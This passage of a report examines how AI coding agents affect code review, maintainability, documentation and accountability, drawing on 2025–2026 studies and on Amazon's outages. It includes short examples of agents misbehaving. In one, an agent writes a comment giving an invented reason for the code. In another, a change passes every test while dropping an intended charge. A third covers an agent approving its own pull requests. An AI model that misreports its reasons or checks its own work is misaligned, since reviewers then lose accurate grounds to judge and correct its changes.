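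Neither result measures exactly what a team needs to know about a submitter. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested knowledge of Trio, not whether participants could explain the lines they had just submitted, and participants took it minutes after finishing the task. The assistant in their study answered requests in a sidebar, whereas a coding agent can do the whole job unattended, which leaves its user less to learn from. However, an engineer who already knows the library misses less learning by using AI than someone new to it.

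People also feel less responsible for code they wrote with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for students without AI. Feeling that code is yours is different from understanding it, but developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) connected the two, saying that people who know their code deeply feel able to fix it faster when something breaks in production.

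### What reviewers take in

Shen and Tamkin compared people who wrote code with people who had it written for them. A reviewer starts from finished code either way, so their result doesn't apply to reviewers. But when an agent wrote the code, there may be no author who can explain it to the reviewer.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* points out that review records show little about how individual reviewers assess AI-authored changes. In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' pull requests that had any recorded review, compared with 25% of those written by people. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's. Such a command might come from a reviewer who understood the code and found a fault, or from one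 who saw a test fail and told the agent to try again.

In the LeadDev survey, most reviewers admitted that they don't understand every detail of AI-generated code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", their term for accepting AI output with hardly any scrutiny. They found that it makes people more confident even when the AI is wrong, so reviewers who skim may overestimate how much they have understood. Asking reviewers is easier than testing them, but a better measure would give them the same changes, let only some of them question an author who knows the code, and then quiz them all.

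### Changing code that somebody else wrote with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how easily developers can change code that someone else wrote with or without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 working solutions with AI assistance and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend the recipe search to take account of cost, without using AI.

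The researchers measured how long the second developer took, how productive the developer felt, how much of the final code the tests ran, and the code's "CodeHealth". CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that falls when software detects patterns known to make code hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions.

| Measure after the second phase | First developer used AI | First developer didn't use AI | p-value |
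|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines run by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In a further analysis, code by habitual AI users scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, by about 0.1 points. Borg and colleagues conclude that they detected no systematic benefit or harm to maintainability.

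The study does not rule out a slowdown with AI-assisted code. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. For the median time, the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the data are compatible with the work taking roughly a fifth longer. The times are also imprecise, because almost half of all participants took breaks and many of them had to estimate how long they had worked.

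The first developers weren't assigned to AI at random either. The AI group consisted of people who liked working with AI, and included more Java beginners. The researchers adjusted for skill in part of their analysis, but the experiment still compares code written by two somewhat different groups.

The result's relevance today depends mostly on the tools participants used. They worked between October 2024 and January 2025, and most commonly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. Nobody gave an autonomous agent the whole task, although one Cursor user said he had felt "more like a product manager than a programmer". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about changes that an agent writes from start to finish and nobody reads.

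One solution in the study may hint at how such code could cause trouble. A participant who used AI as much as possible added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and an outside library. This solution had the second-highest CodeHealth of the first phase. CodeHealth is an average over the files, so adding thousands of tidy lines can raise it, even though reading all the added lines would take 54 hours at 200 lines an hour. Several of the researchers' employers also have a stake in software quality, including CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth measure.

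The second developers in both groups were unfamiliar with the code. The experiment shows that such developers could extend a small program about as easily whether or not its author had used AI. It didn't include a team that had worked with its own agents for two years and no longer knew its own system, so it can't show what happens in that case.

### Complexity, churn and the people who do the repairs

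Studies of whole projects over time are less reassuring. Borg and colleagues summarise a difference-in-differences study of 806 GitHub projects, which found that adopting Cursor greatly increased commits and added lines. Code complexity also rose substantially, as did the number of warnings from static analysis, which searches code for likely faults without running it. The study concludes that the early gains in speed tend to give way to a maintenance burden. Some of the extra warnings may come from having more code. But an experiment where each person makes one change would not detect a gradual build-up of these problems.

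*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* lists other studies that found AI-generated code introduces technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and weakens developers' understanding of the code they own. One, by Xu and colleagues, found that the added output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. This effect wouldn't appear in *Echoes of AI*, because everyone maintained one program and nobody had to look after other people's changes.

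Studies of churn, the rate at which people rewrite or delete code soon after adding it, contradict one another. High churn has long been associated with defects. *Will It Survive?* (2026) agrees with an earlier study that no agent's code churns more than people's. It also lists studies that found that agents' code needed more corrective maintenance, that it needed more follow-up fixes, and that fewer agent commits survived intact. These studies followed different units of code for different lengths of time. One tracked only the first three weeks, and *Will It Survive?* also finds no advantage for agents' code in that period.

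*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines the "disposable code" hypothesis that teams merge agents' code quickly and soon modify or delete it. According to its subtitle, the conclusion depends on measurement choices.

Even an agreed measure of churn would be hard to interpret. *Agentic Much?* (2026) observes that agents delete a lot of code, which could be a sign of trouble, but that when code takes little effort to produce, it also makes sense to build several versions and throw most of them away. Low churn can be misleading too. If the shop's developers avoid the shipping function because they no longer understand it, a study of churn would count every month without changes as a success.

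A team can largely ignore who wrote the code when predicting where it will next need repairs. *Will It Survive?* found that a file's size and recent history predict future changes better than its content does, and that history also predicts them better than authorship does.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, offers a reason why a team can struggle even when its code is clean. She describes a team of students building a product for her entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

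Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, separates two problems that the students had at the same time. A team has cognitive debt if no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. It has intent debt if nobody clearly recorded the goals, limits and reasons behind the system.

A team can record the reasons behind its code without understanding how the code works, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a shop's developers have written down that vouchers are deducted before the check for free shipping, and why. One of them swaps the two steps, expecting only shipping charges to change. Refund totals change too, because refunds use the same calculation, which nobody on the team knew. The team still has its reasons on file but no longer understands its program, a condition called cognitive debt.

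Code has intent debt when nobody recorded the reasons for what it does. Suppose the shop charges for shipping to islands even on orders above 50 euros. Every developer can find the line responsible and explain what it does, but nobody knows whether it reflects a contract with the courier or a mistake, because nobody wrote down the reason.

Storey doesn't claim that AI created either problem. Developers have always worked with code they only partly understood, and no one person needed to understand a whole system as long as the team did collectively. She argues that writing code by hand, even badly, forces people to form some idea of how it works, whereas accepting generated code doesn't. The gap in understanding can therefore grow faster, and it is harder to notice because the code may look fine.

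The argument is plausible and fits Shen and Tamkin's quiz scores, but there is still little evidence that teams accumulate cognitive debt. One group of students getting stuck is an anecdote, and teams that write all their code by hand get stuck too. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), it is unclear how AI-induced cognitive debt appears in practice, what adds to it and when it starts to matter.

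Storey's warning signs include developers who are reluctant to change the system, newcomers who take unusually long to settle in, and knowledge that only one or two people hold. All of these can have other causes. A more specific sign is that developers make changes and get results they didn't expect. The shop could measure this by having developers note, before they run the tests, which results a change should affect. If their predictions get worse from one quarter to the next, the team's understanding of the system is declining, regardless of the code's CodeHealth score.

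### If agents do the maintenance

*Echoes of AI* assumes that people must remain able to change code by hand. Someone who expects agents to do all future maintenance can reject that assumption. An agent doesn't need to remember writing a function, since it can reread the code in seconds. Torvalds has already used AI to make sense of kernel code that was too obscure for him. Storey reports that some people expect AI to increasingly take care of the code itself, and she agrees that it shows promise for reducing technical debt.

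Reading a 150-line change carefully takes about 45 minutes. This could save time later if people have to repair the code themselves and a colleague already understands it. By a rough calculation that counts only repairs, reading is worth the time if the probability of such a repair, multiplied by the hours that understanding would save, is more than 0.75. If understanding would save 15 hours, the probability has to be above 5%. If agents can repair nearly everything and the probability falls to 1%, understanding would have to save more than 75 hours.

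The reply gets stronger as agents improve, but it also depends on how many faults there are. Suppose the shop has 200 faults a year and agents fix 90% of them, which leaves 20 for people. If agents improve to 95% while the shop's code and its faults double, people still have 20 to fix. These will tend to be the hardest ones, such as a double charge that depends on how the payment processor behaves and can't be reproduced from the code.

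The people who have to fix faults in agent-written code will also have had less practice at finding errors, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites research which found that it is still mostly experienced developers who can check and debug AI output, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and less experienced developers. A company can depend on its experienced developers for years, but it will have trouble replacing them if its junior engineers hand over to AI the work that would have taught them the same skills.

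The reply is weakest on intent. An agent can reduce the shop's cognitive debt by tracing every calculation that uses the total after vouchers and explaining the result to the team. But it can't work out from the code why customers pay for shipping to islands if the reason came up only in a phone call with the courier. Storey warns that such reasons are difficult and sometimes impossible to recover later, whereas a team can clean up messy code at any time. She expects agents that lack these reasons to produce solutions that are technically correct but miss the point. An agent asked to make shipping charges consistent might remove the island charge and pass every test, leaving the shop to pay the courier's surcharge on every island order.

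Deciding what to build also takes some knowledge of what already exists. Suppose the shop wants to let customers split an order into two deliveries. Whoever makes that decision needs to know that the program charges for shipping once per order, because otherwise the shop will pay to ship two parcels and charge the customer for one. An agent could point this out if someone thought to ask. Storey, drawing on work by Adam Tornhill, argues that developers come to understand a problem better by working on the solution, and that this stops when AI builds the solution for them.

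The shop's team doesn't need to know every line of the code. The person who decides on split deliveries can leave the loop that adds up the basket to an agent, but has to know that the shop charges per order and whether that was intentional.

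## Whether documentation written by agents helps newcomers and maintainers

A coding agent can describe the online shop's shipping code in seconds, at any length. The description is useful if it helps a new engineer make her first correct change sooner and helps whoever maintains the code a year later make fewer mistakes. An ideal trial would give some developers agent-written documentation, some human-written documentation and some none, then compare their work on unfamiliar code. Three trials from 2026 each cover part of this comparison.

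### More helpful comments, but no faster work

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, tested docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. Their system, Documentary, checks whether a docstring is complete by having an AI model write the function from the docstring and the rest of the file. The model then compares its version with the original, and if the two behave differently, it adds the missing details to the docstring and tries again, by default up to five times.

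Eleven people with up to six years of Python experience each worked on six functions from well-known projects whose code they didn't know. They had ten minutes per task to read a function and make the change described in a developer's real commit message. In three tasks they saw the project's own docstring, if there was one, and in the other three they saw Documentary's.

Participants rated Documentary's docstrings 3.76 out of 5 for help in understanding the code, compared with 2.58 for the originals. For help in changing it, the ratings were 2.85 and 2.15. Both differences were statistically significant, but tasks took an average of 6.48 minutes with either kind of docstring. Eghbali and colleagues chose changes that a test could check, but they report only ratings and times, not how many participants made the change correctly.

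The docstrings were unlikely to save time, because participants could read the function itself and the original changes were all under ten lines. Eleven people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. And many generated docstrings were incomplete. In a separate test on 238 functions, Documentary produced a complete docstring for 53.4%, compared with 34.0% for a single request to the same model. When Documentary marked a docstring complete, the project's tests contradicted it about a third of the time. Documentary used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

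### A contributing guide turned into a map

In *Restructure This*, Feng, Tandan and colleagues (2026) present VisDoc, a system that uses AI to turn a project's long contributing guide into a map of tasks, with short texts and videos for each step. They tested it on Transformers, a large open source library for AI models.

Fourteen newcomers each tried to open a pull request with a new file, translate a line of documentation into Tibetan and create an example script from a template. Seven used only VisDoc. The other seven had the original guide and were allowed to use ChatGPT, and all of them used it. The VisDoc group completed 20 of its 21 tasks within the 30-minute limit, and the other group completed 13 of 21. VisDoc users also found the work less mentally demanding, with a median score of 30 compared with 75.

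The difference in completed tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treated all 42 attempts as independent. Each person made three attempts, and someone who gets lost in the first task may well fail the next two, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The trial supports using AI to reorganise documentation. It is weaker evidence for letting AI supply the content, because VisDoc took its facts from the project's own guide. Four people with open source experience compared VisDoc with the guide and found no major errors or omissions. Some of the control group's trouble came from combining the guide with ChatGPT. One participant complained that the two gave different solutions and that mixing them never worked.

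### Code tours with and without an expert

At Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer, senior developers spent 10 to 20 hours guiding each new hire through the code, often repeating the same explanations. *LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves such explanations as code tours, which lead a learner through the relevant files and explain each stop. AI can write a whole tour or draft one for an expert, who adds the reasons for the design and picks out what matters.

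Kara and colleagues compared expert-guided and AI-only tours of an old finance system with more than 30,000 lines of code. Learners scored 83% on a quiz after expert-guided tours and 57% after AI-only tours. In evaluations by experts, however, the results were almost equal, at 79% and 76.8%.

The quiz result suggests that an expert adds something an AI model can't get from the code. Beko's IT director said that only about 20% of the code handles critical business logic and that AI can't tell a newcomer which 20%. But the size of the advantage depends on the quiz. If it asks about reasons that only the expert-guided tours explain, those tours will almost inevitably lead to better scores.

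### What readers like and what they can do

| Trial | Comparison | Readers' opinions | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eghbali and colleagues | Generated or original docstrings | Generated ones more helpful | Same average time |
| Feng and colleagues | AI-restructured guide, or original guide with ChatGPT | Restructured guide easier to use | 20 or 13 of 21 tasks completed |
| Kara and colleagues | Expert-guided or AI-only tours | Tours better than studying alone | 83% or 57% on the quiz; 79% or 76.8% in expert evaluations |

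Some studies rely on people's opinions of documentation, which are easier to collect than evidence that it improves their work. In *CIAO* (2026), 22 people (15 researchers, five doctoral students and two software developers) used a questionnaire to judge AI-generated descriptions of their own software's architecture. People who know a system can spot errors that a newcomer would miss, but their ratings can't show whether a description teaches a newcomer anything, because they already know what it says.

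Comments can also make people trust code more without helping them judge it better. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) found that both novices and experts adopted more AI-generated JavaScript code when it came with comments, which is an improvement only if the additional code was good. A reviewer at the shop needs comments that help her tell good changes from bad ones.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people understood AI-written postconditions, which state what must be true after a function has run, and how comments of varying quality affected their understanding. The overall finding, as given in the title, is that programmers judge these assertions poorly and with too much confidence. If programmers are overconfident, they may not notice when they have misunderstood something, so their own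 reports of how much a comment helped them are weak evidence.

Experiments on AI-written explanations don't settle the question either. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) gave students either generic or more varied explanations of code. Both groups answered more than 87% of multiple-choice questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. The group with varied explanations did somewhat better on open-ended questions, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Both groups read AI-written text, so the study can't show whether such text is better than a teacher's explanation or no explanation.

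*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) is more positive. It covers 31 papers and reports that AI models can produce documentation at least as good as people's, with occasional inaccuracies. Twenty-five of the papers used laboratory studies, in which participants typically completed programming tasks or debugged code. The review recommends studying more varied developers over longer periods.

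### Starting quickly and maintaining code well

Newcomers first need directions, such as which command runs the tests and who approves a change. Documentation can provide these without explaining what else a change will affect or why the code works as it does, which maintainers need to know.

Feng and colleagues' trial measured how well people followed directions, since translating a line of an AI library's documentation doesn't require understanding the library. The tasks in Eghbali and colleagues' trial were closer to maintenance, but each involved a small change to one function. Each task ended when the participant submitted the change, so a participant who broke another part of the program would not have had to deal with the consequences.

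A good guide might help the shop's new engineer open a pull request for split deliveries on her first day. But if the guide doesn't mention that the program charges for shipping once per order, her change could lose the shop money. A team that measured only the time to a first merged change would count this as a success, so it should also track how often newcomers' changes need repairs.

### What context files do for coding agents

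The largest experiments on documentation had agents as readers. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files on 300 real tasks from 11 popular Python projects without such files, and on 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had added their own. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. Each agent tried every task without a context file and with an AI-generated one. On the less-known projects, it also tried them with the developers' file.

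The table gives the average change compared with having no file:

| | Generated file, popular projects | Generated file, less-known projects | Developers' file, less-known projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | −0.5% | −2% | +2.4% |
| Steps per task | +2.45 | +3.92 | +3.34 |
| Cost per task | +20% | +23% | +19% |

None of the three differences in tasks solved was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but not clearly better than having no file.

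The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. But descriptions of a project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner. An agent can discover the layout by searching, but it may have no way to discover an unusual rule. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out generated files for now and using human-written ones only for instructions missing from the project's other documentation.

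In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's own AGENTS.md. With the file, Codex's median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text it produced fell by 16.6%. The median amount of text it read hardly changed.

The two studies had conflicting results even for similar systems. In the Zurich experiment, Codex with GPT-5.2 took more steps when it had the developers' file, and its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, although both cost estimates are imprecise. Lulla and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, and only on changes of up to 100 lines. They also selected files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions, so their files may have been better than average. They compared a sample of 50 of the agent's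 changes with the originals to make sure it had made a real attempt, but they didn't measure whether its changes were correct, and an agent can also save time by checking its work less.

Newer studies try to find out which factors matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that Lulla and colleagues didn't control for how the agent receives the information, and compares giving the agent the whole file at the start with letting it look up what it needs. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) tests each type of instruction separately.

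A team can use these experiments to judge whether a file helps an agent enough to justify including it, but not whether the file would help a person. The less-known projects contained 3,337 files on average, so an overview that adds nothing for an agent might still save a new engineer an afternoon.

### When a description doesn't match the change

Reviewers usually read an agent's description of a change before they read the code. Gong and colleagues flagged few agent-written descriptions as highly inconsistent with the code, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on two measures of how close a description is in meaning to the code. But such measures mostly show whether the text and the code are about the same thing, so they can't detect when a description gives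 a false reason for the change.

Gong and colleagues also report that projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others. The inconsistent ones that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Much of the gap in merge rates comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests. Projects merged only about eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the merge rates work out to roughly 62% and 82%.

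Some of Copilot's failures were probably unfinished work, which a better description wouldn't have saved. The link between inconsistency and rejection remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, task type and size of the change. Still, a poor description may be a sign of poor code, in which case reviewers were right to reject the change.

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the style of descriptions in 33,596 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI's Codex was the only one that often used headings and lists, and it had the best results:

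| Agent | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Headings probably don't explain much of this. A median of 0.02 hours is just over a minute, so in many cases the person who instructed Codex probably merged the result at once. Codex also made smaller changes. Cursor came second with mostly plain text, even though its pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments. Watanabe and colleagues accept that simpler changes or better code could account for the pattern. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing reviewers the same change with different descriptions.

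*Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers have to do when a change arrives without reasons, evidence or an owner. An agent can't remove this debt by polishing its description of the change if nobody has given it the project's reasons.

### A correct comment with the wrong reason

Suppose the shop also sells its goods over the counter, and an agent has written this function to calculate how many units of a product the website may offer:

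```python
# Returns the number of units that customers can buy online.
# Holds back two units to replace any that arrive damaged.
def available_online(item):
    reserve = 2
    return max(item.stock - reserve, 0)
```

The comment describes the function's behaviour correctly. If five units are in stock, the website offers three, and it never offers fewer than zero. But the shop's reason for holding back two units is different from the one in the comment. The till in the physical store reports its sales only once a night, so some of the recorded stock may already have been sold there.

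The developer had told the agent to hold back two units but hadn't said why, so the agent added the most plausible reason in its comment. The three lines of code don't contradict this reason, and every test passes. Documentary would probably accept the comment too, since an AI model could write the same function from it.

The mistake matters when circumstances change. If the shop switches to sturdier packaging and damage becomes rare, a developer who trusts the comment may set the reserve to zero. The website will then sell products that someone has already carried out of the store. Without the comment, she might have asked a colleague. The shop could avoid this by telling its agents to give a reason only if they can cite where a person stated it, and otherwise to write that the reason is unknown.

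The first line of the comment has a lesser fault, because it adds almost nothing to the function's name. Restating code can still help when the code is hard to read. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes a contributor who had ChatGPT explain a regular expression, a compact pattern for finding text, because "regex is hard to read". Someone who can't read the pattern can't easily check the explanation either, so the safest addition is an example of matching text, which a test can confirm.

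### Out of date, or too long to read

Documentation that was correct when an agent wrote it can become wrong later. Developers at Beko told Kara and colleagues that the code often gets updated without the documentation. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) tested a tool that suggests corrections to a project's introductory page, or README, when the code changes. In the history of 20 projects, the tool found valid corrections that the developers had missed.

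Agents can also add to the work of maintaining documentation. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), keeping documentation, README files and comments consistent with agents' changes takes effort. An agent could do much of this upkeep, since it can reread every comment whenever the code changes.

But this doesn't help if the reason stops applying while the code stays the same. Suppose the shop buys a new till that reports each sale immediately. The website no longer needs to hold back two units, but nobody has edited the function, so a tool that watches for code changes won't react. Someone has to know that the reserve depended on the old till. If the comment had given the true reason, a search for "till" would have found it.

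Agents also make it easy to write more documentation than anyone will read. If each of the 30 changes that the shop's agents submit in a day came with a 600-word description, reading the descriptions alone would take 75 minutes at 240 words a minute, which is all the time one engineer has for review that day.

Extra length can even make a description less accurate. Eghbali and colleagues tried four limits on docstring length, and the second-shortest gave the best results. They suspect that longer docstrings contained unnecessary details, which made it harder for the model to rebuild the function from them. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, the length of a context file had no significant effect on agents' success.

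People find long documents harder to read. In Feng and colleagues' trial, a participant with the original guide said it was difficult to scan large chunks of text, while a VisDoc user was glad not to have to read all of the text. VisDoc's method includes removing repeated and unnecessary instructions.

A docstring detailed enough to rebuild a function is useful to a reader who can't see the code. But someone who maintains a shop's software and is looking at a three-line function can work out what it does, and would learn more from one sentence about the shop's till.

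## Who answers for a change that nobody fully understood

Suppose the online shop merges the agent's change to login permissions, and a customer uses it to read a stranger's order. The developer who instructed the agent had skimmed the code, and the colleague who approved it had seen that the tests passed. Both names are on the record, but neither knew that the new page would show an order to anyone who typed its number.

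It is fair to hold someone accountable for a decision if four things are true. The team named that person in advance, so nobody can claim afterwards that it was someone else's job. The person could have refused. He or she had enough information and time to judge. And a bad decision has consequences, such as having to explain the failure, help repair it or accept closer review for a while. Several people at the shop meet some of these conditions, but for different decisions:

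| | Can refuse to | Is in a position to know | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who instructed the agent | Submit the change | What the change is for | Submitting code without checking it |
| Reviewer | Approve it | What the changed lines do, if there is time to read them | Approving what she didn't check |
| Owner of the login code | Let it into that part of the program | Who must never see an order | Missing a danger that an expert should notice |
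| Manager who set the pace | Demand more changes than people can read | How many changes arrive and how many hours reviewers have | A workload that leaves no time to judge |
| Firm | Use agents on such code at all | How often changes fail | The harm to customers |

The agent isn't in the table because it can't face consequences. The customer will complain to the shop, which has to put things right no matter who made the mistake. Inside the firm, the manager is the easiest person to overlook, since a pull request names its author and approver but not the person who wanted 30 changes a day.

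### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. The Financial Times then reported on an internal email and a briefing note about a run of outages. According to SoylentNews's repost of the article, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

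Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, compares the company's account with the press reports. They differ on four points:

| | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors in a trend of incidents | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Meeting about the outages | Treadwell asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting | It was a routine weekly review |
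| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need it for AI-assisted changes | There are no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| Other safeguards | "Controlled friction" for changes to the most important retail systems | Updated internal guidance |

Both sides accept that the outages happened and that the meeting discussed them. Amazon also concedes that an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its own systems let the mistake do more damage than it should have. AI's part in the wider trend is still disputed. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It may have been removed because it was wrong or because it was unwelcome.

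It is unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a mailing-list copy of the Financial Times article, omits the words "will now" and places the line in the briefing note. The note might describe a plan that Amazon later dropped, or something some teams already did. In either case, Amazon could truthfully deny introducing a new requirement.

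Amazon may have tightened its checks in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced temporary safety practices for roughly 335 systems that can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives their length as 90 days. Amazon's denial is about engineers who work with AI tools, so it doesn't rule out stricter checks on everyone who changes those systems.

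### What a senior engineer's signature adds

Another firm could adopt the rule as reported, whatever Amazon did. A senior engineer adds understanding if she knows something the author and the agent don't, or finds it out by asking. In the wiki incident, she would have had to know that the page was outdated or ask where the advice came from. If she had only confirmed that the engineer's plan matched the wiki, she would have approved the change without adding any understanding of it.

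She also needs time. Suppose four of the shop's six engineers are junior or mid-level and submit 20 of the 30 daily changes. The two senior engineers would each have to sign off ten. If it takes 45 minutes to read a 150-line change carefully, each would spend seven and a half hours a day on review and have almost no time for their own work. They would probably read less carefully or let changes wait.

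Another weakness of the rule is that it applies only if the author admits to using AI. Linux contributors often didn't disclose this when the kernel project asked them to. A rule based on which system a change affects, like the reported 90-day measures, is easier to enforce because software can detect that.

The shop could find out whether sign-off works by counting how often a senior engineer refuses a change, corrects it or asks a question that leads to a correction. If none of this happens in 500 sign-offs, either the changes are excellent or nobody is judging them, and planting a few mistakes would show which. A fall in outages would be weaker evidence, because firms often introduce several safeguards at once after a bad week, and a better week usually follows a very bad one anyway. But even a hurried sign-off may help if authors prepare more carefully because a senior colleague might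 question them.

### Two names but only one person

When a developer writes a change and a colleague approves it, two people have looked at it. If an agent writes the change and the developer who instructed it approves the result, only one person has, though the record may still show two names. That developer is also unlikely to question their own instruction. For example, a developer who asked the agent to let support staff see orders would check that they can, but might not think to check who else can.

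According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer's approval of a pull request from Copilot, GitHub's own agent, doesn't count towards the number of approvals a project requires, and another reviewer must approve it. GitHub's earlier wording applied the rule to the person who had asked Copilot for the change. Under either wording, the rule protects only projects that require approvals.

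GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and the approval lapses if someone adds new code. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own agent.

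A team that lets Copilot both write code and approve changes should check whether Copilot's approval counts for code that Copilot wrote. If it does, and the team requires only one approval, a change could be merged after one person typed an instruction and nobody read the result. The team could at least exclude its login and payment files from Copilot's approval.

The payment-card industry's security standard separates the roles more strictly. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's self-assessment questionnaire, *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), anyone who manually reviews a merchant's custom code before release must know about secure coding and cannot be the "originating code author". Management must then review and approve the change. Someone with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review normally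 involves three people.

Coding agents make it less clear who the author is. If the shop named the agent as the author, the developer who instructed it could serve as the reviewer, and nobody else with knowledge of secure coding would have to review the code. That would defeat the rule's purpose, which WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* describes as a manual review that finds security faults and that nobody can bypass. The shop should therefore treat the developer as the author.

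The standard also allows automated review instead of manual review, in which case it doesn't require a separate human reviewer. Authorised parties must still approve every change to live systems, and the firm must document that approval, the reason for the change and its effect on security. The shop could therefore leave the search for security faults to software, but someone with the authority to accept the release would still have to approve it. Firms too small to separate these roles may use other controls that provide accountability.

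### What reviewers want before they spend time on a change

A separate reviewer can still decide that a change isn't worth reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines how reviewers make that decision when they believe AI wrote most of a pull request. The researchers emailed people who had reviewed code in open source projects, some of which were known to receive agents' work, and advertised on LinkedIn. They collected 261 responses over two months and kept 239. About 78% of these respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

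The survey asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes without further explanation if all automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight kinds of change:

| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
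| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Few respondents would accept security code without an explanation, whoever wrote it. The gap is widest for refactoring, where the reviewer has to trust a claim that nothing else has changed. If the tests pass, Danjou would only spot-check such changes, so many of these reviewers are more cautious than he is. The true gaps may be smaller than those in the table, because the question about people's changes always came first and the one about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

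Before starting a review of an AI-authored change, 66.5% of respondents wanted it to pass its tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Fewer wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8%) or an explicit statement of ownership (32.2%). A vague description was the most common reason to put off or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%. One respondent linked authorship to responsibility, saying, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

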